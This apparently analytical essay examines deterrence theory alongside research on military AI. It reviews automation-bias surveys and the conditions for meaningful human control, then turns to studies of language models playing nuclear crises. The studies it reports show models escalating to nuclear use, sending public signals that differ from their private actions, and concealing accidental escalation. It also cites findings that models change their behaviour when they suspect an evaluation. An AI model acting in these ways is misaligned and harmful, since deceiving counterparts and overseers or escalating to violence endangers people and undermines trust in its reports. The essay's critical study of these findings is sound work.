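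Respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time when the advice came from an AI. The rate rose to 25 per cent among those with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. People who know nothing about AI are wary of it, while those who know a lot are selective about when to rely on it.

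The pattern is plausible, but the evidence is thin for people who know the most about AI, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about it correctly. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and the percentages measure how much people relied on the AI rather than how often it misled them.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the advice against the picture.

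| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first two percentages are shares of all trials. The last row counts only trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusts for differences in AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex. On either measure, the cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. They also changed their answers more often when the source had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it had not (4.6 per cent). Whether the source was an AI or a person made little difference to them.

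Kahn and colleagues interpret the third row as evidence that distrust of good advice was more common than automation bias, and that the cadets' training had not reduced it. But the row probably overstates distrust. The cadets should have received AI advice in about 524 of the easier rounds, and the analysis includes 516 trials, so the analysis seems to include cases where a cadet's first answer already matched the AI's advice. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then be counted as rejecting good advice.

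The difference in automation bias between the cadets and the public is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain because the cadets had more technical education and the public had taken the survey three years earlier. The result is a good reason to doubt that soldiers inevitably defer to machines. But respondents had no lives at stake and no superior waiting for their answers, so we cannot infer from the survey how a tired officer would behave after months of correct advice from a machine.

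More senior people may tend to distrust AI. In the second of Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experiments, national security experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. According to VCU Wilder School, Christopher Whyte ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals. Participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when an AI system had authority to make decisions, but behaved much as people usually do in a crisis when it was only a tactical aid. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) likewise concluded from an exercise about a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that AI could slow decisions.

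Hesitation is useful if the machine has raised a false alarm but harmful if it has detected a real attack. Whyte's results also suggest that people are most careful when the machine is openly in charge. They may be less careful with decision-support systems, which most armed forces prefer because a person still decides.

### When a person in the loop makes the decision

Deterrence theory assumes a decision-maker whose fears and aims determine what happens. A person who must approve what the software proposes fills that role only if he or she could realistically decide otherwise, which takes time, independent information and a reason to disagree. Without these, approval can become a formality.

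Independent information may matter most. In the example of the crisis alarm, the chance of a real attack was 91 per cent. If a separate radar that would detect 95 per cent of real attacks detects nothing, that chance falls to about 33 per cent. If the same faulty program processes the radar data, the radar's result adds no information, and the officer may mistake one error for two confirmations. Systems that combine every source on one screen save time but can hide this problem. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers on an AI's advice in the harder rounds, some of which hid a feature they needed to check that advice.

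Time matters partly because independent evidence arrives later than the first warning. A satellite can detect a missile's flame at launch, but a radar on the other side of the world can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. An officer who must answer before then has to rely on the machine's report alone.

An officer's reason to disagree with a machine can come from training, knowledge of how the system fails, or orders. Petrov knew that the satellites were new and thought five missiles made no sense as a first strike. Institutions can also remove the reason to disagree. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors stem from the organisation rather than the operator's psychology. An officer who expects punishment for overruling a correct machine, but none for obeying a wrong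 one, has little reason to object.

These conditions do not ensure a good decision. The crew of the Vincennes had information that contradicted their judgement and still killed 290 people. But deterrence theory requires only that a threat or a reassurance can change what leaders do, not that leaders are right every time. A message from the other side cannot change a decision that an officer has four seconds to approve.

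Rivals will find it hard to tell whether the conditions are met. When a government promises human control, it says that a person will decide, but not how long that person will have or what evidence they will see. Governments could disclose some of this without revealing their software, for example by stating that no nuclear alert will rest on a single type of sensor, or by describing the checks an officer must complete before passing on a warning. Rivals could not fully verify such statements, but they would learn more from them than from another pledge to keep a human in the loop.

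## How language models behave in simulated crises

An officer who has four seconds to approve a machine's proposal will usually do what the machine proposes. Since 2024, researchers have studied what language models tend to propose by having them play national leaders in invented crises or by asking them what a government should do. The models often escalate, sometimes to nuclear weapons, but how often depends heavily on the design of the test.

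In an early study, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play eight invented nations, which could trade, negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model described the consequences. Each simulation began in peace, with an invasion or with a cyberattack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every model escalated early from all three starting points, in no predictable pattern. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear action. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

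Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) presented language models and national security experts with the same simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. Other researchers have since adapted these methods, including in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which extends Rivera's approach from escalation to legal and moral conduct in war.

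### Payne's nuclear game

The most detailed simulation, which Payne published in February 2026, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had more nuclear warheads (1,944 to 347), and State Beta had more army divisions (140 to 16). Payne made Alpha's young president cautious but afraid of looking weak, and Beta's premier unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks.

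On every turn, each model went through three stages:

1. It assessed the situation, including how well the rival's past actions had matched its words.
2. It predicted the rival's next action.
3. It chose a public signal, which declared what it would do, and a private action, which could be different.

Both sides chose their signals and actions at the same time, so neither could see the other's latest choices first. They picked their actions from a ladder of 30 steps adapted from Kahn's. Eight steps were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten involved nuclear weapons. The models saw a description of each step but not its numerical value.

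The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and the gain grew with the difference between the two steps. A big enough lead ended the game. Nuclear actions, including threats, carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was accidental.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side holding more territory at the deadline would win.

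### Strikes without concessions

Payne counted the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets rather than cities, in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may overstate actual use because it includes every step of escalation from a single tactical strike upwards, and two of those steps are threats of a strategic attack. Such threats appeared in 76 per cent of games.

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning to its pre-crisis position, which models did 45 times, about 7 per cent of all actions. The rival moved down the escalation ladder on the next turn after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which include threats and signals. After tactical nuclear use or a higher step, the rival did so 18 per cent of the time according to the paper's main text and 14 per cent according to its appendix.

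| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended games won against other models | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Deadline games won against other models | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Share of its games in which it reached tactical use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Share of actions that matched its signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0 | 2, both by accident | 1 |

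GPT-5.2 changed the most between the two kinds of game. It won none of its open-ended games against other models and 75 per cent of those with deadlines. It reached tactical use or higher in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. If the deadlines had made no difference, all six of its wins would have fallen in the deadline games by chance about once in 33 times. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also used different scenarios, including a threatened coup and an expected nuclear attack, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

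A known final turn also removes the threat of retaliation. In one game, Claude and GPT-5.2 competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whichever side held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", launched a tactical strike and won. Claude had no turn left to strike back. In a real crisis, the other side would still have its missiles after the deadline. This effect cannot explain every result, though, since half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early.

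Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it once, on turn 4 of a scenario in which it had been told that the enemy was about to launch and that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents escalated its actions to all-out war in the other two games. It had chosen a final warning in one and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, objects that accidents could only escalate and that Payne's totals include them. Luck also affects the comparison between models. Claude never reached all-out war, which Payne treats as a limit it had learned, but it chose the threat two steps below all-out war ten times. If each choice had a 10 per cent chance of an accident, and accidents were equally likely to raise it by one, two or three steps, there was about an even chance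 that at least one of the ten would lead to all-out war.

### Schelling, Kahn and Jervis

The models' use of reputation fits Schelling's theory well. When Claude chose low steps on the escalation ladder, its actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time. When it chose higher steps, it usually went further than it had signalled, and its rivals did not adjust. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, so its rivals predicted that it would hold back and pressed harder. Payne reports that its superior nuclear force did not help, which is what Schelling would have expected.

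Gemini described unpredictability as a useful strategy in 29 per cent of its turns. Schelling argued that a reputation for irrationality can make a threat more believable, an idea known as the rationality of irrationality. The strategy did not work well for Gemini. It won the fewest games, and its rivals rated it the least credible of the three models.

The models also used Kahn's ideas without detailed instruction in them. They wrote about ladders and rungs, usually climbed through intermediate steps, and described the move from conventional to nuclear weapons as a major threshold. They crossed that threshold in almost every game, but mostly stopped short of a higher one, between tactical strikes and all-out war.

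Payne also finds support for escalation dominance, Kahn's idea that a side gains leverage if it can move to a level of conflict that its rival cannot or will not match. Claude won its open-ended games largely by escalating further than its rivals. But the game's scoring gave territory to whichever side chose the higher level of escalation, which partly explains this result.

The models made mistakes that fit Jervis's work on misperception. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than its rivals showed. Gemini twice dismissed GPT-5.2's nuclear threats as bluffs just before GPT-5.2 struck. Models that escalated by accident were told they could say so, but none ever told its rival. Claude sometimes recognised that defensive moves by both sides were escalating a crisis. In one such game it stepped back, and in another it escalated anyway.

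Other results are harder to reconcile with standard deterrence theory. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear weapons on turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. Payne concludes that credibility can encourage aggression as well as prevent it. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible and played for 40 turns without going beyond the lowest nuclear signal, so high credibility alone was not enough to cause rapid escalation. The Claude game was also about a rising power with a chance that might not come again, while the GPT-5.2 game was about keeping allies. With one game of each kind, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the models rather than the scenarios.

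Payne also argues that nuclear threats rarely deterred anyone, because rivals moved down the escalation ladder after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. This is a poor test of deterrence because a deterrent threat works if the rival does not escalate further, but Payne counts only a move down as a success. The paper also does not report how often rivals moved down after conventional actions, so readers cannot tell whether nuclear actions made rivals more or less likely to do so.

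### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked eight models separate multiple-choice questions about what a real country should do, instead of having the models play against each other. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, building nuclear weapons and stopping other states from building them. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country and adding sentences about the stakes. They asked every model each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

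In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose either nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended nuclear force in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

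A model's behaviour in a crisis poorly predicted its choices on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The models agreed almost completely that a country should not build nuclear weapons, choosing that option in at least 99 per cent of answers.

The models' answers depended heavily on which country they were advising. Averaged across the models, the nuclear options made up 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. In a small sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

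The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and the figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. A model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would give it in all five runs about 44 per cent of the time, so this level of agreement does not mean that the models were choosing at random. But on 24 per cent of the questions, the runs included both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. Two staff officers could therefore ask the same model the same question and get very different advice.

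The most consistent model on escalation, Gemini, also recommended nuclear use most often, though it did so in only 1.9 per cent of answers.

The fixed options left out some of the bargaining that deterrence depends on. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Some of the alternatives they proposed combined diplomacy with pressure or attached conditions to an offer. The models also chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing to cooperate if the other side met certain conditions.

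### Why the two studies differ

The figures of 95 per cent and less than 2 per cent seem to describe completely different behaviour, but they measure different things.

| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model's role | Leader of an invented state | Adviser to a real state |
| Opponent | Another model, which responds | None |
| Decisions | About 31 linked actions per game | One answer per question |
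| Way to win | Gain territory | None |
| Nuclear options | 10 of 30 | 2 of 5 |
| Nuclear use | In 95% of games, by Payne's count | In under 2% of answers |

Payne counted the games in which a nuclear weapon was used, and each game gave the two sides many chances to use one. If each of 31 actions had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike. At 10 per cent per action, 96 per cent of games would. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* notes that even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or a higher step in at most 11 per cent of its actions. Payne's models therefore seem to have used nuclear weapons more often per decision than those in the benchmark, but the difference is much smaller than comparing 95 per cent with 2 per cent suggests.

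Part of the remaining difference probably comes from playing against an opponent, whereas each benchmark question was independent of the others. In Payne's game, a model could lose territory and respond to its rival's use of a nuclear weapon with its own. An accident could also turn a threat into a strike, and the other side would respond as though it were deliberate.

The choice of models cannot fully explain the difference between the two studies' results, because GPT-5.2 was tested in both. It reached tactical nuclear use or higher in nine of its fourteen games in Payne's study, but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its benchmark answers. The menu of actions is also unlikely to explain the difference, since nuclear options made up a larger share of the benchmark's menu than of Payne's.

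More alarming wording can explain some of the difference. When Jensen and colleagues added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. Payne's scenarios put the models under more pressure than this, and his scoring also gave them a reason to escalate further.

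### Goals and rules

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that a game's goals cause much of the escalation. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. The models set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. The models also avoided war when the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. But when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

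League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they do not claim to have found the cause. Their result is still a reason to look closely at what Payne's game rewarded. Territory decided the winner, and civilian deaths did not count. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn. A side that attacked alone could win before its rival had a turn to retaliate. Second-strike capability therefore mattered much less than it would in a real crisis.

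Another rule favoured nuclear use over threats. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities earned no more territory than a much milder nuclear threat. Payne included this rule to preserve the distinction between threatening and acting.

The rules also help explain why no model made concessions. A government might give up a province for peace, but Payne's game had no settlement to bargain for, and a side that conceded could only lose ground. Still, the absence of even a symbolic concession in about 650 actions is striking. The result would be better evidence that the models were unwilling to compromise if compromise had offered some benefit.

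Other explanations place the cause in the models themselves. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), two nuclear policy specialists argue that models learn from texts that contain far more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons so that their threats will be believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained only on the public statements could take them too literally.

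There is evidence for both explanations. In Payne's scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini threatened to destroy cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling. The rules and the scenario were the same, so the models must have contributed to the difference. Rivera's models also escalated from a peaceful start, which an urgent goal can't easily explain, although the invented nations' identities may have suggested aims to them.

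League and Dawson propose an experiment that could separate these causes. Researchers would use one fixed version of a model and one scenario, and vary only whether the players had a goal and whether they chose from a menu. They estimate this would take a few hundred runs. If escalation largely disappeared without a goal, Payne's 95 per cent would be better explained by the game than by the models.

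### Few games, assigned leaders and suspected tests

Twenty-one games are enough to show that nuclear use was common under Payne's rules. If they were a random sample of possible games, the true rate of nuclear use would probably be above 75 per cent. But 21 games are too few to support most of the detailed comparisons. For instance, GPT-5.2 and Claude played each other only three times in each kind of game.

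Running more games would not remove a bias that affects every game. League and Dawson compare this to a butcher who rests a thumb on the scale. Weighing the same steak a hundred times gives a precise but wrong answer.

The leaders' personalities may be one such bias. Payne described Beta's leader as unpredictable and intuitive "with bravado", and Gemini used much the same words to explain why its erratic behaviour was useful, so Gemini may have been playing its part well. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and that the differences between them persisted whichever leader they played. This is a good argument that the models differ, but it does not show how any of them would behave without a part to play.

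The prompts also urged action. One warned that backing down would make allies defect, and another that failing to strike first would mean "certain destruction". A model had to explain why restraint was the best strategy if it chose a lower step than it expected from its rival, and why it accepted the risk if it chose the same step or a higher one. Even so, the prompts did not dictate the outcome. In the scenario where Gemini launched an all-out attack by turn 4, Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps, began by returning its forces to their original positions, and eventually won.

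Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the current situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. Payne's two states resembled the Cold War rivals, and the models' training data probably included a great deal about that rivalry. The models may have reproduced arguments from Cold War strategists, but they did not simply repeat the Cold War, which ended without nuclear use.

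A model may behave differently when it suspects a test than when it advises a real government. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds to the evidence that recent models often suspect they are being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's finding that its models sometimes change their behaviour when they recognise an evaluation. This could bias simulation results in either direction. A model might launch missiles more readily because "State Alpha" is obviously fictional, or hold back because it expects researchers to judge it on safety.

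Even accurate results can go out of date quickly. By the end of 2026, newer models had replaced all three of the models Payne tested, and a replacement may behave differently under the same name. Jensen and colleagues tested only English prompts, but they cite a 2026 study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. An armed force would therefore have to test the exact version it planned to use, with the same language, instructions and documents its staff would use.

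### Comparisons with people

Panda and Reddie stress that games between language models are evidence about language models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. Researchers need to give people the same choices to judge whether the models are unusually aggressive. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues used human players or respondents.

Lamparth's 2024 study compared language models with human experts, so it remains important despite its older models. Payne describes its models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models could be more aggressive and that changes to the scenario affected their responses. The crisis offered no nuclear options, so the study cannot show whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less readily than Payne's models did.

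The record of real leaders, who have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, is an imperfect baseline for judging whether Payne's 95 per cent is extreme, because Kennedy and Khrushchev were not trying to win a game. League and Dawson note that wargames encourage human players to act more than they would in reality, so a fair comparison would put people in Payne's game under Payne's rules. The historical record is also short. As Payne points out, it includes only crises that ended without nuclear war, and people might also use nuclear weapons under pressure that no leader has yet faced.

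People do not always yield to nuclear threats either. In Schwartz and Horowitz's first survey, many British respondents still supported crossing Russia's red line in Estonia. Survey respondents are not national leaders, but their answers suggest that refusing to back down is not unique to language models.

Jensen and colleagues want experts to answer the benchmark's questions too. The researchers could then see whether recommending a nuclear threat 8 or 22 per cent of the time is unusual, and whether experts agree with one another more often than five runs of the same model do. They also call for studies of how the models' advice changes people's decisions, since a commander may reject an aggressive recommendation or accept it through automation bias.

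## Whether machine preferences fall outside the theory

If experts played Payne's game and proved more cautious than the models, the result would show that people and models rank outcomes differently. It would not show that deterrence theory is wrong, because the theory has never required all players to have the same preferences. Payne makes the bolder claim that language models add "a new variable" to strategic analysis, namely preferences that shape behaviour "in ways that neither classical rationality nor human cognitive biases capture".

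Payne's main example is GPT-5.2, whose restraint gave way under a deadline. He calls this restraint conditional and thinks the preference behind it still had some effect after the model turned to nuclear weapons. On turn 19 of one game, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes but limited it to military targets in the disputed territory and ruled out population centres.

Payne suspects that the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. If raters favour diplomatic language, a model may come to treat de-escalation as good in itself. Payne says that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this hypothesis, and that differences between the underlying models could also explain the pattern.

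Payne could be right about where the preferences come from and still be wrong that the theory cannot represent them.

### Preferences the theory can already represent

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling assumed that each side calculates its advantages from a consistent set of values, but did not say what those values must be. He used "winning" to mean gaining by one's own values, which may not require beating the adversary. A government that cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about keeping a province can therefore rationally give up the province.

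Payne writes that GPT-5.2 acted against its strategic interests in the open-ended games, but whether it did depends on what those interests were. He assumes that a player seeks the security of its state, perhaps with territory or power as a rough measure, and acknowledges that the code does not specify this. In one game, GPT-5.2 described its aim as recovering territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment". By that standard, losing ground without a nuclear war was at least a partial success.

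Fixed preferences can also produce restraint that ends at a deadline. Suppose a model values winning at 10 and losing at 0, and any use of nuclear weapons subtracts 6. If a nuclear strike is sure to win, striking is worth 4. Waiting is worth more if the model has a better than 40 per cent chance of winning without a strike. On the last turn, a side that is behind no longer has that chance, so the same preferences favour striking. The reasoning is much the same in Fearon's account of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival grows stronger.

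This example does not fit every game, because GPT-5.2 kept waiting in open-ended games it was losing. But it predicted more restraint than its rivals showed, so it may have overestimated its chances, an error Payne compares to human wishful thinking. A consistent ranking and a familiar human bias can together explain most of his main example.

Game theorists can also model preferences that a rival cannot see. They give each player a type, meaning its private characteristics, and let the other players assign a probability to each possible type. Myerson (1992) cites a proof by Mertens and Zamir that a modeller can always make the set of types large enough to represent everything relevant that players don't know about each other. The model's complexity grows quickly as the set gets larger.

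One of the types that Baliga and Sjöström discuss is the "dominant strategy hawk", a player that attacks whatever it expects the other side to do. When striking first brings an advantage, a few such players can cause a war among others who would all prefer peace. Suppose a tenth of all AI systems are hawks of this kind. A second tenth attack if they see at least a 10 per cent chance of being attacked, a third tenth if they see at least a 20 per cent chance, and so on up to 90 per cent. The hawks give the second group reason to attack, which raises the chance of attack to 20 per cent and brings in the third group, and this continues until every system attacks. Without the hawks, all the others could keep the peace. A government therefore needs to know how common hawks are, even if its rival's system probably isn't one.

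### Schelling's agents

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes two ways that bargaining through an agent can strengthen a negotiator's position.

The first is to give the agent instructions that nobody can change in time. If a board of directors authorises its agent to pay $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for months, a seller who knows this must accept that price or lose the sale. An automated launch system is such an agent because its owners fix its instructions in advance.

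The second is to hand the matter to an agent with its own incentives. After a car accident, a driver's threat to sue is not very believable, because a lawsuit may cost more than it brings in. The driver's insurer can make the same threat more effectively, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. A language model whose training has given it preferences that differ from its government's resembles the insurer.

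Schelling did not think that real leaders were fully rational. He called rationality an assumption for building theory, and warned that the results might be "a good approximation of reality or a caricature". He also rejected a single scale from rational to irrational. A decision-maker may have inconsistent values, calculate badly, miss messages, act partly at random, or be a group whose members disagree. His examples included Hitler, Khrushchev, the French Parliament and the radar operators at Pearl Harbor, who did not all have the same defect. He noted that people can deliberately give up some of their rationality, for instance by relying on an agent who lacks it.

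Payne's models therefore have more precedents in the theory than his claim suggests. Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* also describes Schelling's book as the link between John Nash's early work and the game theory developed in the 1960s by Reinhard Selten and John Harsanyi, who introduced types. Types were therefore an early part of the theory, not a later addition to make Schelling's work fit machines.

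The insurer's threat works because both drivers know roughly what the company is trying to achieve. Language models add a new difficulty, because a government that adopts one may not know how the model ranks outcomes, and its rival probably knows less.

### What a quiet system reveals

A government facing a rival's AI system might consider three possible types. An aggressive system attacks at the first opportunity. A deadline system waits to attack until a deadline is about to pass. A restrained system never attacks. The table uses illustrative starting probabilities to show how the government's beliefs should change.

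| Type | At the start | After one quiet week | After twenty quiet weeks | After a deadline passes quietly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deadline | 20% | 29% | 29% | 0% |
| Restrained | 50% | 71% | 71% | 100% |

The first quiet week rules out an aggressive system. The other two types together had a probability of 70 per cent, so the probability of the deadline type rises from 20 per cent to 20/70, or about 29 per cent. The government learns no more from twenty quiet weeks than from one, because deadline and restrained systems behave identically until a deadline arrives.

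Watching the system under a deadline is much more informative, though real systems would be less predictable than these. If a deadline system attacked at only half its deadlines, seeing one pass without an attack would lower the probability that the system is of that type to about 17 per cent, and the government would have to watch several more to be confident.

These beliefs affect what the government should do. Compellence usually needs a deadline, because without one the target can keep putting off its answer. But an ultimatum would create the condition under which a deadline system attacks. By the deterrence formula given earlier, a 29 per cent chance of attack makes an ultimatum worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 40 per cent of the damage the attack would do, even if a restrained system would certainly give in. A demand without a date might work more slowly but be much safer.

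The calculation works only if the government has already considered the deadline type. A government that had considered only aggressive systems, at 30 per cent, and restrained ones, at 70 per cent, would have become certain after one quiet week that it faced a restrained one. No amount of evidence can raise the probability of a type it never considered. Something like this happened in one of Payne's deadline games. On turn 11 of 12, Claude was well ahead and assessed that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

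This is the most persuasive part of Payne's argument. The theory can represent almost any preference once someone has described it, but it cannot predict which preferences a newly trained model will have. If analysts add a type only after seeing the behaviour, the theory will fit every case without predicting any of them.

### When preferences do not hold still

A ranking of outcomes can predict something only if it stays much the same from one choice to the next. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, a model's repeated answers to 11 per cent of the escalation questions included both no escalation and a nuclear option. DeepSeek gave 78 per cent of its nuclear answers on questions where it gave a non-nuclear answer in at least one other run.

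Variation between runs is not necessarily a problem for the theory. The models ran at a setting that makes their word choice partly random, so some variation was to be expected. Schelling allowed for random influences on decisions, and brinkmanship already involves probabilities. If a government knew that its rival's software would recommend a nuclear threat one time in five, it could plan for that as it plans for the chance of an accident.

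Changes in wording are harder for the theory to accommodate. Some give the model new information. When the researchers added a sentence saying that a state's survival was at stake, a model could reasonably give a more forceful answer. But the language of a question should not matter, and in Touchent's study some models were far less willing to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese. If a model prefers restraint in Japanese and a strike in English when the outcomes are the same, no single ranking of those outcomes fits both answers.

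Schelling suggested treating a person with conflicting values as two rational people who settle matters by an erratic vote. An analyst could similarly describe the model as one type in English and another in Japanese. If rephrasing the English question changed the answer again, the analyst would need a third type. Eventually the description would be only a list of questions and answers, which the analyst couldn't use to predict the answer to a new question.

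People also choose differently when someone describes the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, so sensitivity to wording is not unique to machines. It may matter more for a model that advises a government, though, because the model's only information about a crisis is the text its users supply. Whether a rival's threat has any effect could then depend on how a staff officer summarised it.

A software update can make what a government has learned about a rival's system out of date. If the rival in the example of the quiet system installs a new model drawn from the same mix of types, the government's beliefs should return to 30, 20 and 50 per cent, however long the old model had been quiet. If the government cannot observe updates but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of one each month, it can never rule out an aggressive system. Even after a quiet month, it should begin the next one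 with a 3 per cent probability that the system is aggressive. Elections and coups also replace decision-makers, but other governments usually notice them.

Two rivals might also rely on the same model, particularly if its developer lets anyone download it. Many analyses treat the two sides' types as independent. On that assumption, if each side's system has a 30 per cent chance of being aggressive, both are aggressive in 9 per cent of cases, only one in 42 per cent, and neither in 49 per cent. If the two sides share a model, both are aggressive in 30 per cent of cases and neither in 70 per cent. Peace and collision both become more likely, because an aggressive side never meets one that will give way.

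If two governments used the same model, its preferences would be less private, because each could question its own copy to learn how the other's might behave. The answers would be only a rough guide, since the rival's copy would have different instructions and documents, and in the benchmark the models' advice depended heavily on which state they were advising. Game theory can handle types that change or are linked, but the modeler has to specify how fast they change and how strongly they are linked.

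### Who is being deterred

Deterring a machine requires that its choices respond to threats. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observed that threats often cannot control madmen or small children. He suggested that a party might need to know its own values, see its alternatives and calculate with probabilities before anyone can deter it.

That list does not include fear, and a machine like Payne's Universal Schelling Machine could hold back without it if it ranked disaster low enough. By contrast, a system that fires whenever a sensor gives a certain reading does not take threats into account. As Payne wrote in 2019, a fully automatic system "cannot be compelled or deterred, regardless of what its owner intends". Only the people who can switch it on or off have something to lose and can choose how to act.

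Schelling's essay on bargaining describes how an opponent can respond to a commitment. If a buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he will never pay more than $16,000 for a house, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet. Schelling wrote that such a commitment shifts "the locus and personnel of the negotiation". A state facing a machine that ignores threats can likewise threaten the machine's owner, but only before activation or while the owner can still switch it off.

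Deterring the owner works only if the owner knows what the machine is likely to do. Suppose a government would gain 1 by activating a system, perhaps through faster patrols, but a neighbour would certainly inflict a loss of 50 on it if the system attacked that neighbour. If the government thinks the chance of an attack is 1 per cent, its expected loss is 0.5, so it activates the system. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 5 and it should have left the system off. The neighbour's threat fails, despite being large and credible, because the government underestimated the chance of an attack.

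### Whose preferences the machine carries

A military AI system's preferences may come from the government that uses it, the company that trained it or the people who rated its answers. Training may also produce preferences that no one intended.

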